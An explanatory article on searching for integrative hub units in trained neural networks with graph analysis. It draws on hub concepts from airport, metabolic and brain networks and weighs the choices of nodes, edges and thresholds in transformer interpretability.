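# Finding integrative hubs in large neural networks with graph analysis

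## Hubs, modules and the parts of a trained network

In network science, a hub is a part of a system that has unusually many connections, or whose connections join groups that are otherwise barely connected. A trained neural network is also a system of connected parts, so researchers can represent it as a graph and search for hubs. The search is most useful for studying how a large network combines the work of its specialised parts. If a small set of components does this, hub measures might locate it, but it is less clear whether they do. A component can score high simply because it is often active, its activity rises and falls with that of many others, or everything after it depends on it.

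### A graph of airports

The basic terms are easiest to learn from a familiar network, such as flights between cities. *The world-wide air transportation network*, by Guimerà, Mossa and colleagues, uses one week of passenger flights in November 2000 to build a graph of 3,883 cities. Each city is a node, and an edge joins two cities if a non-stop flight runs between them. The graph has 27,051 edges. A city's degree is the number of edges it has. Paris had a degree of 250, London 242 and Anchorage 39.

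This graph doesn't show how busy each route is. We could include that by giving each edge a weight, such as the number of flights a week. A city's strength is then the sum of the weights on its edges. Two cities with ten routes each have the same degree, but the one with more flights has greater strength.

A module is a group of nodes with more or stronger edges among themselves than to the rest of the graph. Guimerà and colleagues found the modules of the air network with an algorithm that uses only the edges. Geography explains much but not all of the result. Most European cities were in the same module as most of Asian Russia, India shared a module with the Arabian Peninsula and north-eastern Africa, and Alaska and Papua New Guinea each formed their own small module. In writing on neural networks, "module" can also mean a group of units that the network uses together for one kind of task.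 The two kinds of module may coincide, but a graph algorithm finds only densely linked groups, so researchers have to check separately whether such a group has a function.

Within each module, a few cities have far more links than their neighbours. These hubs, about 4% of all cities in this case, divide roughly equally into two kinds. Provincial hubs, such as Denver, Copenhagen and Istanbul, have nearly all their links inside their own module. Connector hubs, such as London, Tokyo and Chicago, have links spread over several modules. The usual measure of this spread is the participation coefficient.

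Anchorage is also a connector hub. It shows why identifying modules is useful, because a ranking by degree alone would miss it. Its degree is less than a sixth of Paris's, yet only Paris lies on more of the shortest routes between other cities. Alaska has many airports, most with flights only to other Alaskan airports, so their connections to the rest of the world go through Anchorage.

Guimerà and colleagues also ran the analysis on a randomised version of the graph. The algorithm still returned modules, although the graph no longer had any real ones. Almost no provincial or connector hubs remained.

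### From metabolic maps to brain regions

The two kinds of hub come from a method called functional cartography, which Guimerà and Amaral presented in *Functional cartography of complex metabolic networks* (2005) as a way to draw readable maps of large networks. They pointed out that a map is hardly useful if it draws all towns and roads alike, and that real maps emphasise capitals and main roads. Their method first finds the modules. It then gives each node one of seven roles based on two numbers: how many links the node has inside its module compared with the other members, and how evenly its links spread over all modules. They set the boundaries between the roles heuristically.

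Guimerà and Amaral tried the method on the metabolism of twelve organisms, with chemical compounds as nodes and reactions as edges. To test whether the roles had biological meaning, they counted how often a compound present in one species was missing from another. Connector hubs were the best conserved, as expected. Surprisingly, compounds with few links spread over several modules were better conserved than provincial hubs with many more links. One such compound, N-carbamoyl-L-aspartate, takes part in only three reactions, but it connects the chemistry of pyrimidines (building blocks of DNA and RNA) to the core of the metabolism. Guimerà and Amaral suggested that a module may contain other routes around a provincial hub, while links between modules are hard to replace. Conservation is indirect evidence, because it suggests that organisms need a compound without showing what the compound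 does for them.

*Identification and Classification of Hubs in Brain Networks* (Sporns, Honey and Kötter, 2007) applied the scheme to published data on the fibre pathways of macaque and cat cortex. In the macaque, the visual area V4 qualified as a provincial hub because virtually all its neighbours were inside visual cortex. Area 46, in the prefrontal cortex, qualified as a connector hub, with links to visual, somatosensory and motor regions. In the cat, every high-degree region was a connector hub. The researchers simulated "lesions" by deleting nodes from the graph and recalculating its overall structure, so the results are not evidence about behaviour. *Mapping the Structural Core of Human Cerebral Cortex* later reported both kinds of hub in people.

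Along with the terms for hubs, researchers adopted claims about what hubs do. *Hierarchical modularity in human brain functional networks* (2010) assigned provincial hubs a key role in processing within modules and connector hubs a key role between them. Stanley, Dagenbach and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in global and regional modularity associated with increasing working memory load*, included function in their definition of connector hubs as nodes that join modules, "allowing for the global integration of information". Sporns, in *Network attributes for segregation and integration in the human brain*, wrote that hubs "ensure efficient communication and information integration". Researchers had inferred much of this from where hubs sit in the network, as Bertolero, Yeo and colleagues (2018) acknowledged in *A mechanistic model of connector hubs, modularity, and cognition*.

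Some evidence comes from brain activity as well as network position. Bertolero, Yeo and D'Esposito (2015), in *The modular and integrative functional architecture of the human brain*, compared a map of connector nodes with 9,208 experiments on 77 mental tasks. Activity at connector nodes rose with the number of cognitive functions that a task engaged, while activity at nodes with mostly local links did not. This fits the idea that connector nodes integrate information, but it fits equally well with the idea that they coordinate traffic between modules without merging anything, which the paper itself allows. The 2018 work leaned towards coordination, proposing that connector hubs adjust the connections among their neighbours, which keeps the modules distinct and still lets information pass between them where a task requires it.

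Brain damage offers another kind of test. *Neuropsychological evidence of multi-domain network hubs in the human thalamus* tests the prediction that a lesion in a hub should impair many cognitive domains and a lesion in a specialised part only a few, and it reports support for this from patients. Broad impairment shows that many functions need the region, but not that the region integrates them. A blocked artery also impairs many functions, although the artery only supplies blood.

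### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. The list starts as a code for the token and its position in the text. Each layer adds to it, and by the last layer it holds what the model needs to predict the next token. In the standard design, layers affect one another only through this stream. For example, a component in layer 3 changes the stream, and a component in layer 9 reads either that change or the further changes it causes in the layers between. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and a stream of 768 numbers per token, which is tiny by current standards but makes its parts easy to count.

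Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights for that token and every earlier one, then adds the weighted mixture of their information to the residual stream. The small GPT-2 has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all, so a graph with one node per head fits on a page. However, one head may do different jobs on different texts.

Each layer also contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the sum through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed pattern to the stream in proportion to the result. The small GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons per layer, or nearly 37,000 altogether.

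In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many MLPs side by side, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Using experts as nodes keeps the graph to a manageable size even for a very large model, but it treats a large group of neurons as one item. Despite the name, an expert need not correspond to a subject a person would recognise, because training determines how the experts divide the work.

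Single neurons have a different drawback, which is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's internal activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. Each pattern is called a feature, and many features respond to something a person can name, such as text in French. A transcoder is a similar tool that rebuilds an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features can stand in for the MLP's neurons. Both tools reproduce the original only approximately, so a hub among features may reflect the dictionary as well as the model.

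A unit is any component that an analyst treats as one item, such as a neuron, a head, an expert or a feature. Individual coordinates of the residual stream can also serve as nodes. The whole stream is a poor choice of node because every head and neuron reads from it and adds to it, so it would be the biggest hub in any transformer, even an untrained one.

### Three conditions for an integrative hub

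A connector airport passes travellers from one region to another, and they leave it as they came. The word "integrative" promises more than that. An integrative hub is a unit that meets three conditions:

- **Position:** it links modules.
- **Combination:** it combines what they carry, so that its output depends on their signals jointly.
- **Need:** its removal harms the joint work of the modules more than the work of each alone.

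A toy case shows how these differ. Suppose a small network receives pictures of cards, each showing a red or blue circle or square, with all four combinations equally common. One module works out the colour and another the shape. The network has to name the colour, name the shape, and say whether the card belongs to a set of red squares and blue circles. The question about the set requires both modules, because half the cards of each colour and half of each shape belong to it, so knowing only the colour or only the shape doesn't help.

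A different unit might pass the colour signal to the shape module, where other units compare colour with shape. Without it, the network still names colours and shapes correctly but can only guess about the set. This unit has the right position and passes the test of need, but it combines nothing because it carries only the colour signal. *On the nature of explanations offered by network science* (Bassett and Bertolero, 2019) makes the same point about brain lesions, using the example of a dirt bike. If the chain breaks, the rear wheel stops, but it would be wrong to infer that the chain generates the force.

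Other units in the toy network could fail in other ways. One might supply a constant signal that all the others depend on. It would have edges throughout the network, but removing it would ruin all three answers, so it isn't especially needed for the joint question. Two units might each compare colour with shape and pass on the same answer. Both combine the features, but removing either one does no harm because the other still supplies the answer. A unit in a later module that only prepares the output might receive the finished answer from a neighbour. Its activity would then reflect colour and shape jointly, even though the comparison took place elsewhere and all its edges stay inside its own module.

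Position is the easiest of the three conditions to establish, since it requires only a graph and a division into modules. Bassett and Bertolero call analyses of the participation coefficient "necessarily descriptive" for this reason. They argue that a mechanistic explanation needs several lines of evidence, with correlations and the effects of damage each providing part of it. A claim of integration in a trained network therefore needs a separate measurement for each condition.

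### The steps of the search

The analyst first chooses the nodes and edges. An edge may be based on the trained weights, on how closely two units' activities vary together, or on how much changing one unit alters another. An algorithm then divides the graph into modules. The analyst scores every unit on its degree or strength and on how widely its edges spread across the modules, then repeats the scoring on a randomised or untrained comparison network to see which scores appear without the structure being studied. The analyst also tests whether the top hubs form a rich club, meaning that they link to each other more densely than the comparison network predicts. Much of this follows the 2018 workflow of Bertolero and colleagues, who correlated the activity of 264 regions in brain scans, kept the strongest correlations as edges, found the modules and scored each region. For the remaining candidates,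 the analyst measures whether a unit's activity carries information that depends on two modules together. Finally, the analyst ablates the unit by switching it off or replacing its activity, and compares the loss on tasks that require both modules with the loss on tasks that require only one, and with the loss after removing ordinary units that are just as active.

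## Choosing the nodes and edges

The same model can have different hubs depending on how its nodes and edges are chosen, and no later step will fix a poor choice.

### Coordinates of the residual stream

The residual stream is a convenient source of nodes because it has the same length at every layer and takes little code to record. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built their graphs this way in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*. They call the coordinates of a layer's hidden state neurons, and the hubs they tested are among these coordinates. However, the coordinates depend on the choice of axes, and in theory no choice is better than any other.

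Take two coordinates, x and y, that are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 1. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2

Both have a variance of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. Their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so their correlation is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. If an edge requires a correlation above 0.5, only the second pair has an edge, although both pairs describe the same data.

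The design of a transformer gives no reason to prefer the residual stream's standard coordinates to rotated ones. Attention heads and neurons read from and write to the stream only through weight matrices, so an engineer can rotate the stream, rotate those matrices to match, and get the same output as before. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for storing language models in four-bit numbers, relies on this. A hub search on the coordinates could therefore find different hubs before and after a rotation, even though the model does the same thing. Models that use LayerNorm, such as GPT-2, are an exception because LayerNorm subtracts the average of all coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. The small GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, so the stream can still be rotated within the other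 767.

In practice the coordinates are not entirely arbitrary, because some of them behave unlike random directions. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), of the AI company Anthropic, investigated the cause. They ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors, and provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update of each parameter separately. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* explains the reasoning with a thought experiment. If you rotate a network's parameters, train it, and rotate them back, plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

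*From Attention to Activation* supports this explanation. Using a version of Adam that works on rotated gradients, along with a change to the attention formula, cut the kurtosis of the hidden states from 1,657 to 3.1. Kurtosis measures how extreme the outliers are, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. So a coordinate that stands out in a trained model may do so because of the optimiser rather than because of its function.

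*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that separately trained copies of one architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. Its evidence comes from small models, but if the hypothesis holds more widely, coordinate 200 in one copy, along with any hub found there, has no counterpart in another copy.

This problem undermines the case for treating a single coordinate as a part with a function. It does not undermine the main result of Zheng and colleagues, who used the correlations to estimate how well a model would predict a given text. They used the same axes throughout, so their method could work whatever the axes mean. A simple check is to rotate the recorded activity at random and run the search again.

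### Neurons and heads

MLP neurons are a less arbitrary choice of node. Each neuron applies its nonlinear function to its own input, so mixing neurons by a rotation would change what the layer computes. Reordering them doesn't change the computation, as the proof in *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) illustrates, and only renames the nodes.

An attention head is also a sound node when taken whole, but the individual numbers inside it are not sound nodes. A head first turns what it reads into a short vector, then turns that vector into what it adds to the residual stream. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) shows that any invertible change of the short vector's axes has no effect if the second step undoes it. Only the product of the two weight matrices therefore has a fixed meaning.

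Some attention graphs use positions in the input as nodes. In *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 62,480 such graphs, one per attention head. A hub in one of these graphs is a place in the text or image, so it can't be a component that integrates modules. In ordinary text, the hub would also often be trivial because it would be the first token. *From Attention to Activation* reports that models such as Llama attend most to the first token in 98% of heads.

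The main objection to using neurons as nodes remains that one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes the concepts as directions that are not at right angles to one another. Activating one therefore slightly activates others, which researchers call interference.

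Superposition can produce a false connector hub. Suppose that one text in ten is about chess, another one in ten is in Korean, and no text is both. The chess units form one module and the Korean units another, and each unit is on for its own texts and off otherwise. A neuron that is on for both kinds of text and off otherwise correlates at 0.67 with every unit in either module, while the chess units correlate at −0.11 with the Korean units. Its edges make it look like an ideal connector hub, but it never receives signals from both modules on the same text, so it has nothing to combine. Going back to the inputs can reveal this by showing whether the edges to the two modules come from the same texts.

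### Learned features

Learned features are meant to separate such mixtures. A sparse autoencoder can learn one feature for chess and another for Korean, and each would then have edges only in its own module.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) make the most developed case for building graphs from features. They trained cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. By their measures, these features were more interpretable than the model's own neurons, even after the researchers set weak neuron activity to zero.

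When the largest dictionary for an 18-layer test model, with 10 million features, replaced the model's MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original's in only half of the test cases. A single concept can also be split across several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them, only narrower features that each covered some of the prompts. Larger dictionaries seemed to make features narrower still, so in a hub search, a unit's degree can grow with the size of the dictionary. A unit that feeds one "during" feature in a small dictionary might feed ten in a large one. The researchers grouped similar features by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough.

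Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) also weaken the case for features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, they examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if what it reads and what it writes both closely match a single neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Such features are a minority of each dictionary, but they fire far more often than the rest. In late layers they made up roughly half or more of all feature activity.

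Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. In most configurations, more than half of the features that appeared in both transcoders were neuron features. In a dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 recurred. This is close to 20,480, the total if each neuron in that layer is counted twice, once for positive and once for negative activity. In one of their two training setups, the other features had often barely moved from their random starting values.

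Transcoders can still be useful. Neurons almost never fired cleanly on specific two-word phrases, whereas the selected transcoder feature did so for about three quarters of them. Neurons were also harder to interpret once the comparison included their weaker activity. The study covers dense models of up to 27 billion parameters, mostly without cross-layer transcoders, so it provides little evidence about the dictionaries of Ameisen and colleagues or about mixture-of-experts models.

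In late layers, strongly active neurons, split by the sign of their activity, are a reasonable choice of nodes and don't require a second network. Features are more useful in early layers and for rare, specific concepts. Anyone who uses features should train two dictionaries from different starting points and distrust any hub that appears in only one.

Whole layers can be nodes too. Nicolini, in *Connections to network neuroscience*, suggests looking for hub layers that act as bottlenecks between other layers, but this is only a proposal. A layer holds so many unrelated processes that nearly every layer would seem to join several modules. The same concern applies, to a lesser degree, to using experts as nodes.

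### Edges from the weights

An MLP neuron reads the stream through its input weights and adds to it through its output weights. To find the direct connection from one neuron to another in a later layer, multiply the first one's output weights by the second one's input weights, number by number, and add up the products:

w(s→t) = (output weights of s) · (input weights of t)

If the stream had three coordinates, with output weights (2, 0, −1) and input weights (1, 3, −2), the connection would be 2 + 0 + 2 = 4. Researchers call this a virtual weight because the model doesn't store it as a single parameter. Its advantage over measures computed from individual coordinates is that it stays the same when the stream is rotated.

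Some units need an adjustment. Many recent models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums and so has two lists of input weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that at high activity the sum or the difference of the two lists, depending on sign, is a good stand-in for a single list. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so the analyst first has to add up its output weights for all layers before the target. Two heads are connected by a matrix rather than a single number. The analyst can summarise the matrix by its size, such as the root of the sum of its squared entries, but this loses the sign.

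A weight graph shows how one unit could directly affect another. It leaves out indirect effects through other units, and it doesn't show whether the model ever uses the connection. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. Because millions of features share the same residual stream, nearly every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. Most of a hub's strength in such a graph may therefore come from connections that have no effect.

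One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how the two features are active on real text. Ameisen and colleagues used

w(s→t) × mean(a(s) × a(t)) / mean(a(t))

where a is a feature's activity and the means run over many tokens. Far more of the game feature's top connections then made sense. But some tiny weights rose to the top just because the two features are often active together, so the measure is partly a co-activation measure. It also misses suppression: if one feature reliably keeps another silent, their joint activity is zero and the edge disappears.

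Edge strengths also depend on how the weights are scaled. For a neuron with the common ReLU function, which passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero, you can double the input weights and halve the output weights without changing the model's output. Comparing raw strengths therefore makes little sense unless the analyst has put the weights on the same scale.

### Edges from co-activation

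For a co-activation graph, the analyst runs the model on text, records each unit's activity at every token, and correlates the records. The usual measure is Pearson's correlation. For two units with activities x and y at token k, and averages x̄ and ȳ over all tokens,

r = Σ(xₖ − x̄)(yₖ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xₖ − x̄)² × Σ(yₖ − ȳ)²]

The correlation coefficient is 1 if two variables rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

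The formula takes one number per unit and token, but an attention head produces a vector, which has 64 numbers in the small GPT-2. Replacing the vector with its length discards its direction. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) keeps more information because it measures how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same tokens. For units with a single number, linear CKA equals the square of Pearson's r, so it is never negative. CKA should be computed on the vectors the head adds to the residual stream rather than on those inside the head, whose axes are arbitrary.

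Features are hard to correlate because they are nearly always zero. In the 10-million-feature dictionary of Ameisen and colleagues, about 88 were active on an average token. Suppose two features are each active on one token in 10,000 and never together, perhaps because one suppresses the other. Their correlation is about −0.0001, which no threshold would keep. But in a sample of 10,000 tokens, two features that each fire once, by chance on the same token, have a correlation of 1. It is safer to use many more tokens, require a minimum number of joint activations, and divide the number of tokens on which both features are active by the number on which at least one is. Edges can also be weighted by synergy, the information that two units provide only together.

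A co-activation edge is not evidence that one unit influences another, whichever formula is used. If unit A drives both B and C and correlates at 0.8 with each, B and C will correlate at 0.64 even if they are otherwise unrelated. Neurons in the same layer can't influence one another during one pass through the model, because each takes its input from the stream before any of them has added to it. Coordinates of the stream at a single layer can't influence one another either, and Zheng and colleagues drew each of their graphs within one layer. A hub in one of those graphs is a coordinate that varies with many others, perhaps because they all depend on the same earlier unit.

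Correlation graphs can still help find stable patterns. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the set of neurons in the top 1% by degree changed less across inputs than the set of hubs chosen by activity. The paper interprets this as a sign of a persistent core but does not call it direct evidence of mediation.

### Edges from interventions

Activation patching measures a unit's influence directly, by changing its activity. The analyst runs the model on two prompts, a clean one such as "The capital of France is" and a corrupted one such as "The capital of Italy is". The analyst then repeats the clean run with one unit's activity replaced by its value from the corrupted run, and measures how much the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome" changes. To test an edge between two units, the analyst replaces only what the later unit receives from the earlier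 one. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes path patching, which extends this to a route through several units.

Each edge requires a separate run for each pair of prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) estimates that even GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 edges if the nodes are attention heads, MLPs and the residual stream. Testing them all on 1,000 pairs of prompts would therefore take roughly 10 million runs.

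Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from calculus. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies it to edges:

change in score ≈ (corrupted value − clean value) · (gradient of the score)

The gradient measures how fast the score changes as the value on an edge changes. For each pair of prompts, two forward runs and one backward run give the values and gradients for all edges, so 1,000 pairs require 3,000 runs instead of 10 million.

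The estimate assumes that the score changes at a steady rate, so it can be badly wrong when the rate varies. Suppose the score rises one-for-one with an edge's value up to 2 and then stays flat. If the clean value is 3 and the corrupted value is 1, patching lowers the score by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. *SAGE* (2024) discusses this failure and a remedy called integrated gradients. This method averages the gradient over several points between the two values. Here the average gradient is 0.5, and 0.5 × (1 − 3) gives the correct change of −1. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses this version for all its experiments.

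These scores measure how much an edge matters to the model's answer on one task, not how much the first unit changes the second. *Beyond Patching* adds up the absolute scores of a unit's edges, which gives the unit's strength in the graph. A high strength may only mean that the answer depends on the unit.

The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues do put the effect of one unit on the next on the edges. A node is a feature at a particular token. There are also nodes for the input tokens, for possible outputs, and for the errors where the transcoder fails to match the model. An edge is the source's activity times its connection to the target:

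A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here w includes the route through the residual stream and the routes through attention heads that carry information between tokens, with the attention patterns fixed at their values on that prompt. The edges into a feature sum to its input before the nonlinear step, apart from constant terms. One graph shows how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital" and "Analytics" both feed features that promote an acronym starting with "DA", and suppressing either word's features in the model weakened these acronym features. The acronym features are close to what an integrative unit should look like, at least on this prompt.

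Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call such edges exact, given the attention patterns and the normalisation. Because the graph takes the attention patterns as given, it doesn't explain why a head attends to a particular token, which is the interesting part. When a model continues a story with "Aunt Sally", for example, the graph shows only that "Sally" came from an earlier "Sally". *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents a method for tracing the signals that lead a head to attend where it does. An attribution graph also leaves out features that are inactive because something suppressed them, unless the analyst adds them by hand.

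A direct edge shows only part of a unit's influence on another. Hanna and Ameisen studied how Qwen-3 models complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", the article that fits the upcoming word "accountant". In cases where the model had failed, strengthening the features for "accountant" made "an" much more likely. This benefit largely disappeared when the researchers froze all other features, leaving only the direct effect. To include indirect paths, Ameisen and colleagues make the edge weights positive and scale those into each node to sum to 1. They then multiply the weights along each path and add the products. If the edge from s to t has weight 0.1, and the only other path runs through a third node with weights 0.5 and 0.4, the total influence of s on t is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

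Influence computed this way predicted the effects of real interventions fairly well. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the model, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence scores. They also compared the effects of the same disturbances in the model and in the simplified version used to build the graph. These effects agreed well one layer later but diverged more with each further layer. This is a problem for a hub search because the edges that join modules at very different depths are the least certain.

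### Sign, direction and averaging

Many graph algorithms are designed for positive edges, but virtual weights, correlations and attributions can all be negative. If you keep the signs, a unit with edges of +3 and −3 has a strength of zero. Taking absolute values avoids this but removes the distinction between help and suppression, and dropping negative edges loses suppression entirely. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, Ameisen and colleagues found that features for known people suppress "can't answer" features. Building one graph of positive edges and another of negative edges keeps more information.

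Edges in weight graphs and causal graphs run from earlier layers to later ones. It helps to count incoming and outgoing edges separately, because a unit that combines two modules needs input from both. But a unit's depth limits both counts. In GPT-2 small, a neuron in the first layer can send output to 33,792 neurons in later layers, a neuron in the second-to-last layer to 3,072, and a neuron in the last layer to none. A unit should therefore be judged a hub only by comparison with others in its own layer.

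Attribution scores differ from prompt to prompt, so researchers usually average them. An edge that scores +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half averages zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* uses absolute scores, which don't cancel out. However, averaging brings back the problem of the chess and Korean neuron, because its edges to the two modules come from different prompts but appear together in the average. Keeping a separate graph for each prompt lets the analyst count how often a unit has strong edges to both modules at once.

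Correlations over mixed texts have a related problem. Two units that are uncorrelated within English and within French will still correlate over a mixture of the two if both are more active in French. Computing the correlations separately for each language would reveal this.

### Thresholds

A complete graph quickly becomes very large. For Qwen2.5-14B, Zheng and colleagues had 5,120 units per layer, so the correlation matrix for one layer has about 26 million entries. Half are duplicates because the matrix is symmetric. At four bytes per entry, one matrix takes about 105 megabytes, and storing one for each of 10,000 texts, roughly the number they used per model, would take about a terabyte. A matrix covering all the neurons in the small GPT-2 would have 1.4 billion entries.

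Analysts therefore discard weak edges, using one of two rules. A threshold by value keeps every edge above a fixed number, such as a correlation of 0.5. Edges in every graph then meet the same minimum strength, but one graph may keep ten times as many edges as another, and its units will have higher degrees for that reason alone. A threshold by density keeps a fixed share of the edges. This gives every graph a comparable number of edges, but where correlations are generally weak, many of the remaining edges are noise. *Surface Cues Over Structure* (2026), which tests language models on graphs of brain activity, uses a density threshold that keeps the top 10% of positive edges, and defines the 20 regions with the highest degree as hubs.

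The shortest texts used by Zheng and colleagues are 256 tokens long. At that length, correlations between unrelated units scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so well over 10,000 of 13 million distinct pairs would exceed 0.2 in absolute value by chance. The noise is worse in real text because neighbouring tokens resemble each other and so provide less independent evidence.

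Zheng and colleagues removed 90% of the edges and could still predict how well the model handled a text with little loss of accuracy. When they kept only 1%, or about 51 edges per unit in the 5,120-unit graph, the predictions still explained more than 60% of the variance. The strong edges therefore contain most of the predictive information, but this doesn't show that the same units remain hubs. Repeating the ranking at several thresholds would test this.

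Attribution graphs also need pruning, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. On one acronym prompt, four pruning settings left 236, 137, 55 and 27 nodes. A unit's degree in the pruned graph therefore depends on the setting, and it counts only edges that matter to the output being studied.

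| Choice | What speaks for it | How a bad choice shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes: stream coordinates | Easy to record | Hubs change after a random rotation |
| Nodes: MLP neurons | Part of the model itself; cannot be rotated freely | Edges to different modules come from unrelated texts |
| Nodes: heads or experts | Small graph, clear boundaries | Nearly every node seems to join several modules |
| Nodes: learned features | Can separate concepts that share a neuron | Hubs vanish or split in a second dictionary |
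| Edges: weights | Directed; the same for all inputs; unaffected by rotation | Strong edges join units that are never active together |
| Edges: co-activation | Cheap; needs only recorded activity | Edges disappear within a single language or topic |
| Edges: attribution patching | Estimates each edge's effect on the answer | Actual patching gives a different effect, often where the gradient was near zero |
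| Edges: attribution graph | Directed effects of one unit on another | Large error nodes, or attention patterns that do the real work |
| Threshold by value | An edge means the same in every graph | Number of edges varies widely between graphs |
| Threshold by density | Graphs have comparable numbers of edges | Hubs change with the share kept, or shuffled data give similar edges |

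## How these graphs differ from anatomical connectivity

Most claims about the function of hubs come from brain research. A brain hub may be a region that has many nerve fibres, one whose activity resembles that of many other regions, or one that influences many other regions. A claim about one kind of hub may not hold for the others, so we need to know which kind of brain graph a claim came from before applying it to a trained network.

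### Three kinds of brain connectivity

Anatomical connectivity, also called structural connectivity, is the physical wiring of the brain. In small animals, researchers can trace it with an electron microscope. *Uncovering the Transcriptional Correlates of Hub Connectivity in Neural Networks* (Arnatkevičiūtė, Fulcher and Fornito, 2019) describes such a map of 279 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. In mice, researchers inject tracers that travel along nerve fibres and show where the fibres end, so each connection has a direction. In people, they mostly use diffusion MRI, which follows the movement of water along the fibres. In *Group-common and individual-specific effects of structure–function coupling in human brain networks*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) divided the cortex into 400 regions, traced 40 million likely fibre paths in each brain, and based the edges on the number of paths between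 regions. Diffusion MRI is imprecise and doesn't show which way signals travel.

Functional connectivity is a statistical dependence between the activity of two neurons or regions. Chen and colleagues measured it with functional MRI, which records changes in blood oxygen, and calculated Pearson's correlation between the signals of each pair of regions. Such a correlation does not show what causes it.

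Effective connectivity is the influence that one neuron or region has on another. In people, researchers usually have to infer it from recordings. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* (Friston, Moran and Seth, 2013) reviews the two main methods for estimating directed connections. In dynamic causal modelling, researchers write equations for how activity in each region changes activity in the others, add a model of how neural activity produces the recorded signal, and compare how well different versions explain the data. Granger causality tests whether one signal's past helps predict another signal beyond what the second signal's own past predicts. Friston and colleagues class it as functional connectivity despite its name, because it detects a dependence between recorded signals.

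In the worm, researchers can measure influence directly. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated neurons with light while recording the rest of the brain, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons.

### How well wiring predicts activity

In Chen and colleagues' data, the strength of a direct fibre connection correlated with functional connectivity at about 0.4 for group averages and 0.3 for individuals. A correlation of 0.4 means fibre connection strength accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in functional connectivity. *Beyond tractography in brain connectivity mapping with dMRI morphometry and functional networks* gives a typical range of 0.3 to 0.6 for such correlations.

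Indirect connections explain part of the gap between functional and anatomical connectivity. Two regions without a shared fibre can still influence each other through a third, and *Network communication models improve the behavioral and functional predictive utility* reports a substantially better match between the two kinds of connectivity after including such paths. Chen and colleagues trained a graph neural network to predict each functional connection from the wiring up to two steps away from either region. Its predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.95 for group averages and nearly 0.7 for individuals. The arrangement of the connections mattered as well as their number, because the correlation for individuals fell to about 0.3 after training on rewired brains, in which each region kept its degree but had different neighbours.

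However, the figure of 0.95 is a poor measure of how well one person's wiring predicts that person's brain activity, because the network also received the identity of each region and could learn which regions tend to be active together in people generally. In one dataset, a prediction from one person's wiring correlated at 0.685 with that person's functional connectivity and at 0.669 with other people's.

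More precise measurements of anatomy don't necessarily match functional connectivity better. *Distinct structure-function relationships across cortical regions and connectivity scales* found that functional connectivity in rats correlated with wiring estimated by diffusion MRI, but not significantly with wiring measured by tracers.

The match between wiring and activity also varies across the brain. Chen and colleagues found that it was closest in sensory and motor areas and weakest in association areas, which support more complex functions. Arnatkevičiūtė and colleagues report that many hubs are in association areas, so wiring predicts activity least well where a search is most likely to find hubs.

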